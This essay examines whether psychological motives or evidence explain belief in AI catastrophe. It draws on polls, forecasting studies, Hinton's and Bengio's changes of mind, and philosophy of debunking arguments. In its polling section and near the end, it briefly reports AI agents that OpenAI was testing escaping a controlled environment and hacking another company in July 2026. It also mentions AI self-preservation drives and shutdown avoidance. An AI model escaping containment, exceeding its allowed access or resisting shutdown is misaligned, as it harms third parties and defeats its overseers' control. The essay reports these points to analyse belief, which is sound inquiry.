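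Anxiety could be a cause or an effect of expecting AI catastrophe. Coxon spoke of a persistent "feeling of impending doom" at Anthropic, but anyone who thought their work could help to kill everybody would feel something similar, so a critic can't assume that the feeling caused his belief. Separating cause from effect requires personality scores from before people heard the argument, such as those that long-running studies collect from teenagers. Even then, a stable temperament wouldn't easily explain the recent rise in researchers' estimates.

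### Whether people live as if they believed it

Some critics doubt that people who predict AI catastrophe really believe in it. The blog post *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) states that none of the people who predict an AI apocalypse have changed their lives, and compares them with Christians who say that heaven awaits them but don't look forward to dying. The essay *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* suggests that a sincere believer in imminent superintelligence might rationally respond with some mixture of building a bunker, quitting their job and joining the cause.

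The blog post is wrong about careers. Hinton left Google, Benton and Coxon left Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and started a group that forecasts AI development. Many others work on the danger for a living.

Staying in a job doesn't prove insincerity either. Hubinger and Coxon both think AI could kill everyone, but only Coxon resigned. Their choices also depend on whether leaving makes the catastrophe less likely. If the company would fill the post within a month, quitting achieves little except publicity, while a safety researcher who stays may do some good. Coxon told the Stanford audience that he hadn't ruled out having more impact "by staying and doing safety research". The charge of insincerity is more serious against someone who works on making models more capable and does nothing to reduce the danger, while saying that this work endangers everyone. Coxon nearly fit that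 description for most of three years, and moved to safety research only a week before he resigned.

People's savings and family plans are harder to observe than their resignations, which they tend to announce, but we can still work out what the belief implies for saving. Someone aged 35 who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance still expects a 90% chance of avoiding it. In the United States, more than one in ten people alive at 35 die before 65 anyway, and nobody takes saving for retirement as a sign that people doubt they could die early. A 10% risk justifies saving only slightly less, which an outsider wouldn't notice.

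If the chance of catastrophe were 95%, money saved for old age would have only about one chance in twenty of being useful, so critics could fairly ask why a person who gave that estimate still saved hard for retirement. A fair survey would therefore compare how much people with high and low estimates save, instead of asking whether "doomers" save. It would also need to ask what they expect if things go well, since some think a successful superintelligence would make everyone rich, which is another reason not to save.

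Having children proves even less. Americans had many children in the 1950s, when fear of nuclear war was common. A parent may also think a short life is better than none.

Bunkers are a poor test because they would be useless against the danger believers describe, a machine clever enough to kill everyone. In *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025), Nate Soares makes a similar point about the companies' safety measures when he says it is silly to talk about seat belts while driving towards a cliff. Political campaigning makes more sense on his view, and he has co-written a book calling for superintelligence not to be built.

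## Checking whether arguments and events explain the belief better

The ordinary alternative to all the psychological explanations is that people heard the argument for AI catastrophe, or saw what AI systems could do, and were convinced. Most believers would give this explanation themselves.

If arguments and events explain the belief, people who have met the arguments should view the risk differently from similar people who haven't. Believers and doubters should be able to name the premises they disagree about, and should change their estimates when relevant evidence arrives. Someone who expects AI catastrophe mainly because the belief meets a need may also know the arguments, but seeing one refuted shouldn't change their estimate much.

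### Hearing the argument for the first time

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides direct evidence of how the argument affects people who hear it. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Soares also took questions. Of the 89 people who answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, 29 gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and 6 gave a lower one.

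Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. We would expect roughly this pattern if the argument itself matters, because people who already know it have taken it into account.

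But the study had no control group that heard a talk about something else, everyone knew what the speaker hoped they would conclude, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. A good speaker can also persuade newcomers with a bad argument. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't, which doesn't fit well with the idea that exposure produces worry. This is probably because everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so even the newcomers were unusually worried when they arrived.

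### What experts know about AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a link between familiarity and worry among people who work on AI. He emailed 1,090 of them, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and estimates that 10% responded. About two-thirds of his 111 respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his study.

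Field found two clusters of views. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Other experts see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. These are only tendencies, and many people mix the two views. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

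The clusters support the prediction about premises, since worry goes with particular beliefs about how AI will behave. But some of the correlation is built in, because someone who thinks of AI as a tool will naturally say it has an off switch.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gathering power help with almost any goal. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, which seems too strong a claim for a correlation of this size. Also, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge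 in advanced systems, so some people who barely knew the term must have accepted the idea behind it.

People may also become familiar with AI safety ideas because they are already worried. A frightened engineer has a reason to read about AI safety, and a safety researcher has to. Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew the idea well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people (23% of 111) knew the idea well, and about four of them agreed. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, the figure for the other 16 would be 25%. A small number of safety researchers could therefore account for a good part of the gap.

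An experiment can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage to read. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

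### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave its participants far longer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The collaboration ran in April and May 2023.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics: nine superforecasters and two subject experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Many came recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, or by other effective altruists. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Participants argued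 in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the opposing view.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
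| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than that of AI catastrophe because it excludes a permanent loss of control that leaves billions of people alive.

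Few participants changed their forecasts because of what the other side said. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and so was hardly less worried than before. The last gave no reason.

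### Where the disagreement came from

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap. They found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides hadn't listened to each other, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted by Ethical Psychology, also concludes that differences in access to information don't explain the gap.

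They then asked whether the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely various events were and how dangerous they would consider AI if each happened. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a system had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart on this calculation. On average, they could expect the answer to narrow that gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%.

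That is a small share, but arithmetic limits how large it can be. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later reaching 1% or above, and even 1% is far below 20%.

A gap this large could also come from several smaller disagreements. Suppose a catastrophe required seven things to go wrong in succession. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the total at 21%, while someone who gave each step 40% would put it at 0.16%. Those totals are close to the two groups' final medians. If the groups disagreed in this way, learning the truth about one step would resolve only part of their disagreement.

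Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. They gave fairly similar chances of severe harm over the next thousand years, but the concerned group expected the danger much sooner. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

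These rested on wider assumptions about the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

The concerned participants may rely on long arguments simply because they are predicting something unprecedented. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that anyone who does this has to offer a longer argument, since they have no precedent to point to. Another replied that this was probably right, but that the concerned participants might still be biased in judging such arguments, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. A superforecaster,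 by contrast, would have lost little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%. A third commenter asked whether the same people trust long arguments about other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, attachment to the conclusion becomes a better explanation.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

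The project partly fits the ordinary explanation. The two sides could say which premises divided them, but weeks of exposure to the arguments barely changed their views. The second result is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, because the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly. The sceptics had discussed AI risk in the earlier tournament, and anyone the arguments had persuaded there wouldn't have qualified as a sceptic. The Harvard newcomers are better evidence of how people respond when they first hear the arguments.

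Opponents in other fields often fail to agree too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with an opponent whether either of them had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. So the stubbornness of people who argue about AI doesn't need a special psychological explanation.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

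A change of mind is more informative when the person had a reason not to change. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent decades developing the methods behind modern AI, and both became alarmed in 2023.

Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan. One reason he changed his mind was how machines share knowledge. In an interview quoted by Fortune, he explained that many copies of a program can each learn something different and pass it to all the others at once, as if 10,000 people knew whatever any one of them had learned.

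Bengio gives a fuller account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read Stuart Russell's book on the subject before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument, but kept working as before because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he looked for its failures first. Within a month or two, its command of language and apparent reasoning had impressed him, and GPT-4 was better still, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He became 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Then he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such a system controllable.

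Bengio's case separates the effect of the argument from the effect of events. He had known the argument for years without acting on it. Then he saw something he hadn't expected and revised one of its premises, how soon the machines would arrive. A lifelong temperament can't explain that timing. A career interest can't either, because the new belief threatened his sense that his work was good for society; he told Time that it was like learning that you had been building a bomb.

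Other causes remain possible. Bengio says he often thought about his young grandchild, and he assumes biases still affect his thinking. The child was born before ChatGPT's release, so the birth alone doesn't explain why Bengio changed his mind when he did, but it may have made the danger harder to ignore. Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he hadn't been able to sleep for months. That shows he was distressed, but not whether the distress came before or after his conclusion.

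A historian could check parts of these accounts. Bengio's papers and talks from before 2022 should show that he thought human-level AI was far off, and his messages from that winter might show when he began to worry. Nobody can check in this way whether ChatGPT caused the change, because people often give a sensible reason for changing their minds without knowing whether it was the real one.

The two cases aren't independent either, since Bengio cites a talk Hinton gave in May 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and still put his p(doom) below 1% that December, according to a post that Field cites. Three people with similar expertise and professional interests reached different conclusions from the same events, so the events can't be the whole explanation.

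### Polls after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked into another company's systems. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger publicly estimated the risk. If events drive the belief, concern should have risen between polls taken before and after that summer.

The best evidence comes from a question Reuters/Ipsos has repeated since March. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large, this rise could be due to chance, which can produce a difference of nearly four points. But the September figure was the highest since the question began, so public opinion was at least a little more negative than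 before the July hack. Still, people can think AI is harming society through lost jobs or data centres without expecting a catastrophe.

Other concerns about AI were growing too. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. A hack doesn't explain that increase, so part of any rise in fear of AI may reflect a broader turn against AI in general.

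Two different polls appear to show a larger jump, but they can't show which way opinion moved, because the later headline figure includes people who saw only a moderate risk. In the YouGov poll that SmarterArticles describes, 53% of Americans said in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The headline figure in a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken on 13–15 September 2026, was 63%. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), that included 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance might well call that a moderate risk but wouldn't call the event likely. Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37%, and the ten-point rise becomes a sixteen-point fall.

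These polls also don't show whether people were responding to the hack or to the warnings that followed it. Someone worried by the hack is responding to something an AI system did, while someone worried by a researcher's resignation is relying on that researcher's judgement. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Comparing how their answers changed after that news with how the answers of people who missed it changed would be more useful than another headline percentage.

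The evidence about experts is weaker. The answers to AI Impacts' latest survey date from December 2024, and support for a slowdown in the newer survey of researchers doesn't measure p(doom). Public concern probably rose slightly, but it is still unknown whether experts' concern did.

### Responding to events for bad reasons

Even a clear rise wouldn't show that people had reasoned well. Someone who is afraid of flying may become more afraid after every crash on the news, although the risk of flying has hardly changed. Their fear responds to how vivid the crashes are rather than how much they reveal about the danger.

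A belief can respond to evidence even if a psychological need helped to produce it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which discussing the evidence with a chatbot durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Many people assume that believers ignore evidence against these theories because the theories meet psychological needs. The result may mean that need had less to do with the beliefs than people thought, or that beliefs that meet a need can still give way to evidence, so seeing a belief change doesn't reveal where it came from.

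Good news is a better test than bad news, because an anxious person should find good news harder to accept. The concerned forecasters who became less worried in 2023 did accept some good news, which was that governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. But that news was easy to welcome because it meant other people were coming to agree with them.

Motives can also affect what people take an event to mean. Say a safety campaigner and an investor in AI companies both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% before the July hack. The campaigner thinks such a hack is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't, and raises the estimate to 43%. The investor thinks early accidents lead companies to fix their systems, so such a hack is twice as likely if AI isn't heading for catastrophe as if it is, and lowers the estimate to 11%. Both calculated correctly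 from their assumptions, so if their motives influenced them, it was when they judged how likely the hack would be in each case.

People find it harder to adjust that decision to suit themselves if they make it before anyone knows what will happen. In 2023, the 22 forecasters wrote down how much particular events would change their minds, and the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory could. The Forecasting Research Institute could now ask all of them for a new estimate and compare any change with what they predicted. A sceptic who has since seen such a demonstration without changing their estimate would need to explain why, as would a concerned participant who has ignored a reassuring result.

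## Deciding what an explanation shows about the truth of the belief

If a critic proved that some people expect AI catastrophe because of money, temperament or a lost faith, defenders of the belief would probably reply that this doesn't matter. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy, because a claim with an embarrassing origin can still be true.

Karl Marx reportedly had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing, and someone has suggested that his theory of alienation came from it. The philosopher Guy Kahane says in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that it would be absurd to think this diagnosis, if correct, cast doubt on the theory. To do that, a critic has to find flaws in Marx's reasons. Likewise, if a biographer showed that Yudkowsky was terrified of death, the argument that a machine with almost any goal has reason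 to gather power would be no stronger or weaker.

But Kahane thinks a belief's origins are sometimes relevant. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, nobody should trust the resulting belief.

### Lewis and the bank balance

C. S. Lewis gave the best-known version of the objection in a 1941 essay, excerpted in Futility Closet (2023). In his example, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. A friend who suspects wishful thinking will learn nothing about the balance by studying the man's psychology. The friend has to check the arithmetic, and psychology has an error to explain only if the arithmetic is wrong.

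Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father make a point about triangles and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he never needed to refute anybody. According to FEE, a free-market foundation, Lewis's targets were Freudians, who attribute admiration for Elizabeth I to a mother complex, and Marxists, who attribute support for economic freedom to the supporters' class.

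Andrew Ng's letter about the psychology of AI doom has the form Lewis described, since it discusses people's motives without first addressing the merits of their belief, though Ng argues about the merits elsewhere. A critic who has already given reasons to think a belief is false, as Adam Becker has, may reasonably ask where it came from.

Lewis's rule is too strict, though, because in his example anybody can do the sum. Nobody can calculate the chance of AI catastrophe that way, and most people have to rely partly on what experts tell them. When we rely on someone's word, it matters what besides the evidence might have led them to say it.

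Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen. At a contest for young musicians, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, but you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can give his opinion less weight without first proving that Aksel played worse, because you have a separate reason to think that fathers judge their own children generously. But if he points out that Kirsten left out a whole page of the music, you can check that against the score, and his relationship to Aksel no longer matters.

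Ballantyne contrasts this with a kind of reasoning he rejects, which amounts to Bulverism. It runs as follows: I am right, so my opponent is wrong, and since my opponent is clever and has seen the same evidence, the mistake must come from bias. Someone who reasons like this never has to change their mind about anything. An acceptable charge of bias needs evidence that doesn't depend on already knowing who is right about AI.

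### Freud on beliefs that people want to be true

Freud was more careful than the Freudians Lewis complained about. In *The Future of an Illusion* he argued that religious beliefs get their strength from very old wishes for protection, justice and a life after death. He called these beliefs illusions, by which he meant that a wish plays a large part in producing them, whether or not they are true. A poor girl's belief that a prince will come and marry her is an illusion in this sense, even though this has occasionally happened. Aristotle's belief that vermin grow out of dung was an error rather than an illusion, because he had no particular wish for it to be true.

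Freud also kept his psychology separate from his case against religion. He said that others had made that case long before psychoanalysis existed, and that defenders of religion had as much right to use his method as he did.

He did think a wish was grounds for some suspicion. It would be very nice, he wrote, if there were a kind creator, a moral order and an afterlife, but it is odd that these are exactly what we would want. Few of the ways the world could be would suit us so well, so a belief that fits our wishes this closely may well owe something to them. That is a fair worry about someone who expects a machine to make them immortal, or who expects AI to make everybody rich without serious danger.

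Wishful thinking is harder to use as an explanation for the expectation of extinction, because very few people want extinction. A critic could suggest a less obvious wish, such as a wish to live at the most important moment in history. But someone could suggest a hidden wish behind any belief, including the belief that AI is safe, so the critic needs evidence that the wish exists and affects what people conclude.

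### When a cause undermines a belief

Every belief has a cause, so showing that a belief has one isn't enough to discredit it. Kahane says it depends on whether the cause tracks the truth, which roughly means that it would tend to lead people to a different belief if the facts were different. He calls causes that don't do this "off track". His example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does. She would admire him just as much for doing the opposite, so other people can't learn anything about him from her admiration.

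A debunking argument therefore needs two premises, that a certain cause explains why a person holds a belief and that this cause doesn't track the truth. A person who learns that both are true is no longer justified in holding the belief. Kahane complains that writers often start with a surprising guess about where a view came from, treat it as established, and then announce that they have discredited the view.

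The premise about the cause is harder to establish than it looks. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, and so might never have believed in relativity. His modest musical talent helps explain his belief, but it is no reason to doubt the theory. Kahane concludes that a cause that doesn't track the truth undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for causes that do.

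Many explanations of why people expect AI catastrophe fail at this point. The Extropians' wish to become posthuman may explain why they looked at the question early, much as a lack of musical talent may have led Einstein to physics. To debunk their conclusion, a critic would have to show that they would have reached it whatever they had found. That is difficult in Yudkowsky's case, because his conclusion changed while his wish for a superhuman future didn't.

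A belief can also have a bad origin and gain good support later. Perhaps Marx's illness first gave him his view, and he then looked for reasons and found some that would convince a healthy person. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the motive also affects how the person judges the reasons. An anxious student might take up AI safety because she is frightened, and then spend five years testing whether AI systems resist being shut down. Whether her anxiety still undermines her belief depends on whether reassuring results would have changed her mind.

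Even a successful debunking argument shows only that certain people aren't justified in holding a belief. The belief may still be true, and other people may hold it for better reasons.

Kahane thinks debunking matters most where people have only their intuitions to go on. He has ethics in mind, but people who argue about AI also reach that point. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, for example, disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. People can give some reasons for their answer to that question, but probably not enough to settle it. Choosing a probability also takes judgement. An argument may persuade someone that AI catastrophe is a real possibility, but it rarely establishes whether the probability is 3% or 15%, and a nervous temperament or worried friends could easily affect which number they choose. A debunking explanation therefore casts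 more doubt on their estimate than on the argument.

### How much a motive should weaken a warning

An example with invented numbers shows how much a motive can matter. Someone gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, then hears that an expert is alarmed. Such experts have a 60% chance of being alarmed if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the expert is alarmed in 60 of those. There is no danger in the other 900, but the expert is alarmed in 180 of them. The danger is therefore real in 60 of the 240 cases where the expert is alarmed, so the expert's alarm should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%.

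Now suppose half of these experts would be alarmed whatever the facts were, because of their temperament, their friends or their income, while the other half judge as before. The chance of alarm rises to 80% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. The 1,000 cases now include 80 correct alarms and 540 false ones, so an alarm raises the estimate only to about 13%.

| Share of experts who would be alarmed regardless | Chance of alarm if the danger is real | Chance of alarm if it isn't | Estimate after one alarm |
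|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| A quarter | 70% | 40% | 16% |
| Half | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The last row shows Kahane's case, in which the cause makes experts equally likely to be alarmed whether or not the danger is real. Their alarm is then not evidence either way, so the estimate stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if experts were less likely to be alarmed when the danger was real than when it wasn't, and none of the usual explanations implies that.

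Someone who raised their estimate to 25% on the expert's word should lower it to 13% after learning about the motive. This drop reverses part of the earlier rise and is not evidence that AI is safe.

The example assumes that the original 10% didn't depend on the same experts. If someone took that figure from AI Impacts' survey of researchers, and half of those researchers would have been alarmed regardless, the 10% would be in doubt too. The person would then need another starting figure, which they couldn't get from an account of the researchers' motives.

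Weak testimony can also add up. In the version where half the experts would be alarmed regardless, four alarmed experts raise the estimate from 10% to 26%, slightly more than one expert from a group without the motive would. This holds only if the four reach their views independently. If they are colleagues who eat lunch together and have the same funder, their testimony may be little more evidence than that of one expert.

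A motive to be alarmed doesn't weaken the evidence from an expert who isn't alarmed. In the same version, that expert must belong to the half who judge by the facts, so the expert's calm lowers the estimate from 10% to about 5%, just as it would if nobody had a motive. The same holds whenever people say the opposite of what their known motives would lead them to say, which is part of why Hinton's and Bengio's alarm mattered.

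All of this concerns how much to trust an expert's word. Other people can check any argument the expert gives and try to repeat any experiment the expert reports. OpenAI's agents hacked into another company in July 2026, and that is true even if the people who talked about it afterwards enjoyed the attention.

Motives can still affect which facts people mention. A campaigner who knows of 20 safety tests may describe only the one with a frightening result, and describe it accurately. Checking that test won't reveal the omission, so a reader has to ask about the other 19. A company that publishes only its reassuring tests misleads people in the same way.

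### People who enjoy the end of the world

Many people like stories in which the world ends, and critics sometimes use this to explain belief in warnings about climate change or AI. The philosopher Neil Levy takes the idea fairly seriously in *Dreaming of the End of the World*. If we find such stories attractive, we may accept a forecast of disaster more readily than we should.

He thinks that many people who say they believe strange things are really absorbed in a kind of make-believe, like some viewers of the television series *Ancient Aliens*. They accept weak evidence and seldom act on what they say. In May 2012 an international Ipsos poll found that one person in seven thought the end of the world was near, and 8% said it would come that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar was due to end. Few of them seem to have acted on this belief, for example by taking out large loans that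 they expected never to repay.

Climate scientists who predict catastrophe don't behave like that. They gather evidence while well-funded sceptics look for mistakes in it. They are anxious about the future, and some have decided not to have children. Levy concludes that our fascination with the end of the world has little to do with why these scientists expect serious harm, although it may explain why some other people enjoy hearing about that harm. This fascination can therefore make an audience's alarm nearly worthless as evidence while barely reducing the value of the scientists' alarm.

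Levy's point about evidence is more useful here than his point about behaviour. Changing your life for a belief suggests that you really hold it, but sincere people can be wrong. Some Millerites reportedly abandoned their businesses before Christ's expected return in 1844. (Levy notes that there are only a few such reports, most of them anecdotal.)

He thinks it is "probably too soon to judge" whether the experts who fear AI catastrophe are true believers responding to good evidence. Several of them have since left well-paid jobs because of that fear, so the main doubt, at least about those people, is no longer whether they are sincere. Their evidence is harder to assess because nobody can yet check a prediction about whether people could control a superintelligence.

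Levy also looks at how many experts agree. The biologist Paul Ehrlich convinced relatively few of them that mass starvation was coming, and almost none predicted a new ice age in the 1970s, although people often say they did. Most scientific papers that made a prediction in that decade forecast warming. Researchers take the danger from AI far more seriously than they would a fringe prophecy, but most of them don't expect a catastrophe.

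### Explaining why other people aren't worried

People who dismiss the danger have motives too, and believers have offered psychological explanations for why they dismiss it. One of the fullest is PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. PauseAI campaigns to pause AI development and ends the essay by asking readers to protest, donate or join, so it has an interest in whether people believe the danger is real.

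According to PauseAI, most people first meet the idea of extinction by AI with ridicule and disbelief. It blames several things for this:

- normalcy bias, a tendency to assume that life will go on as usual even when a disaster is under way
- cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of meeting an idea that conflicts with what we already believe, which people may relieve by rejecting the idea
- a belief that technology has mostly been good for us and will go on being so
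- reluctance to think about death
- pride, among researchers who would have to admit that their life's work is dangerous

Other doubters have a financial interest, since an investor or employee of an AI company would lose a great deal if governments stopped its work.

PauseAI makes the mistake Lewis described when it states that AI "is in fact dangerous" and then asks why people find that hard to accept. This is natural enough in a guide for campaigners, who already agree about the danger, but it gives a doubter no reason to change their mind.

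PauseAI's explanation of doubt also has trouble with the questions that an explanation of fear has to answer. It doesn't compare doubters with similar people who worry. PauseAI says about 80% of people show signs of normalcy bias in disasters, but if people who fear AI are just as likely to show them, the bias can't explain why others aren't afraid.

The link between the bias and the doubt is also weak. PauseAI's examples are mostly of people who were slow to act in an emergency. Survivors of the 11 September 2001 attacks took an average of six minutes to start leaving the towers, and about 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. They had just felt or heard something terrible happen to the building. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone has usually heard only an argument, and may find it unconvincing without being slow to notice anything.

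Another example is the engineer Roger Boisjoly, who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 because he thought its seals would fail. His managers went ahead, and the shuttle was destroyed. The story is well known because his warning was right. An engineer who objects to a launch that then goes smoothly doesn't become famous, so stories like this can't show how often managers are wrong to dismiss a warning.

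If normalcy bias were the main cause of doubt, newcomers should dismiss the danger at first and become frightened only after long thought, as PauseAI says they do. The evidence is mixed. Few British adults bring up AI unprompted, which fits that prediction. But about half of Americans accept the danger when a pollster raises it, and most of the newcomers at the Harvard event grew more worried in a single evening. Even allowing for Harvard's unusual audience, people shouldn't be this easy to persuade if most of them automatically reject the idea.

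Cognitive dissonance is harder to test. PauseAI suggests that people who call AI safety a cult or a marketing trick may do so out of fear and denial. Some of them may, but if every objection is treated as a symptom of denial, no objection can be evidence against that explanation. The theory is also awkward for a group that predicts disaster because, as Levy mentions, the psychologist Leon Festinger based it on apocalyptic groups, many of whose members became more fervent after the world failed to end.

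Two of the supposed biases that PauseAI lists as reasons why the danger is hard to believe are also arguments against it. People point out that every earlier prediction of the end of the world has failed, and that most new technologies have done more good than harm. Both points are evidence, and a campaigner who treats them as biases avoids having to answer them. The argument from failed predictions, for example, has strengths and weaknesses that have nothing to do with psychology.

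PauseAI's best evidence comes from Yoshua Bengio. Asked why he hadn't worried earlier, he said it is very hard for your ego to accept that your work of several decades might be dangerous, and that he "didn't want to think too much about it". This is better evidence than a general remark about human nature, because he describes a particular motive and eventually changed his mind despite it. But he also believed at the time that human-level AI was remote, which gave him an ordinary reason not to worry much. The two explanations may both be right, since a researcher who didn't want to worry would have been glad to believe that human-level AI was far off.

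If the motive was real, the reassurance that such researchers gave counts for less. In the invented example, an expert who isn't alarmed lowers the estimate from 10% to about 5%. If half of the experts would stay calm whatever the facts were, that expert's calm lowers it only to 8%. Even a very strong motive can't raise the estimate above 10%, so explaining why people deny a danger doesn't show that the danger exists.

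### When motives on both sides cancel

Both sides have motives. Ignoring them all and looking only at the arguments works if the motives are about equally strong and only the experts' word is in question. The same invented figures show why it matters to treat both sides alike. In this example, two experts from different organisations reach their views independently, and one is alarmed while the other is calm. "Motive" in the table means that half of the experts at that organisation would have said the same thing whatever the facts were.

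| Who has a motive | Estimate after hearing both, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| Neither expert | 14% |
| Only the alarmed expert | 7% |
| Only the calm expert | 21% |
| Both experts | 10% |

A reader who looks for motives only among the alarmed ends up at 7%, and one who looks only among the calm ends up at 21%, though both calculated correctly from the same two experts' opinions. When both experts have a motive, the reader ends up almost exactly where they started, because neither opinion is strong evidence any longer and combining them doesn't give a balanced view of the danger.

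Opposing motives don't cancel out when one is much stronger than the other. An employee with shares worth several million dollars probably has a stronger motive to think AI is safe than a campaigner on an ordinary salary has to think it is dangerous. But the employee can lose the shares and find another career, while the campaigner may have built a whole circle of friends around the cause. Comparing these motives requires measuring how much each one affects what people believe. Counting the motives on each side isn't enough, because anyone can make either list longer.

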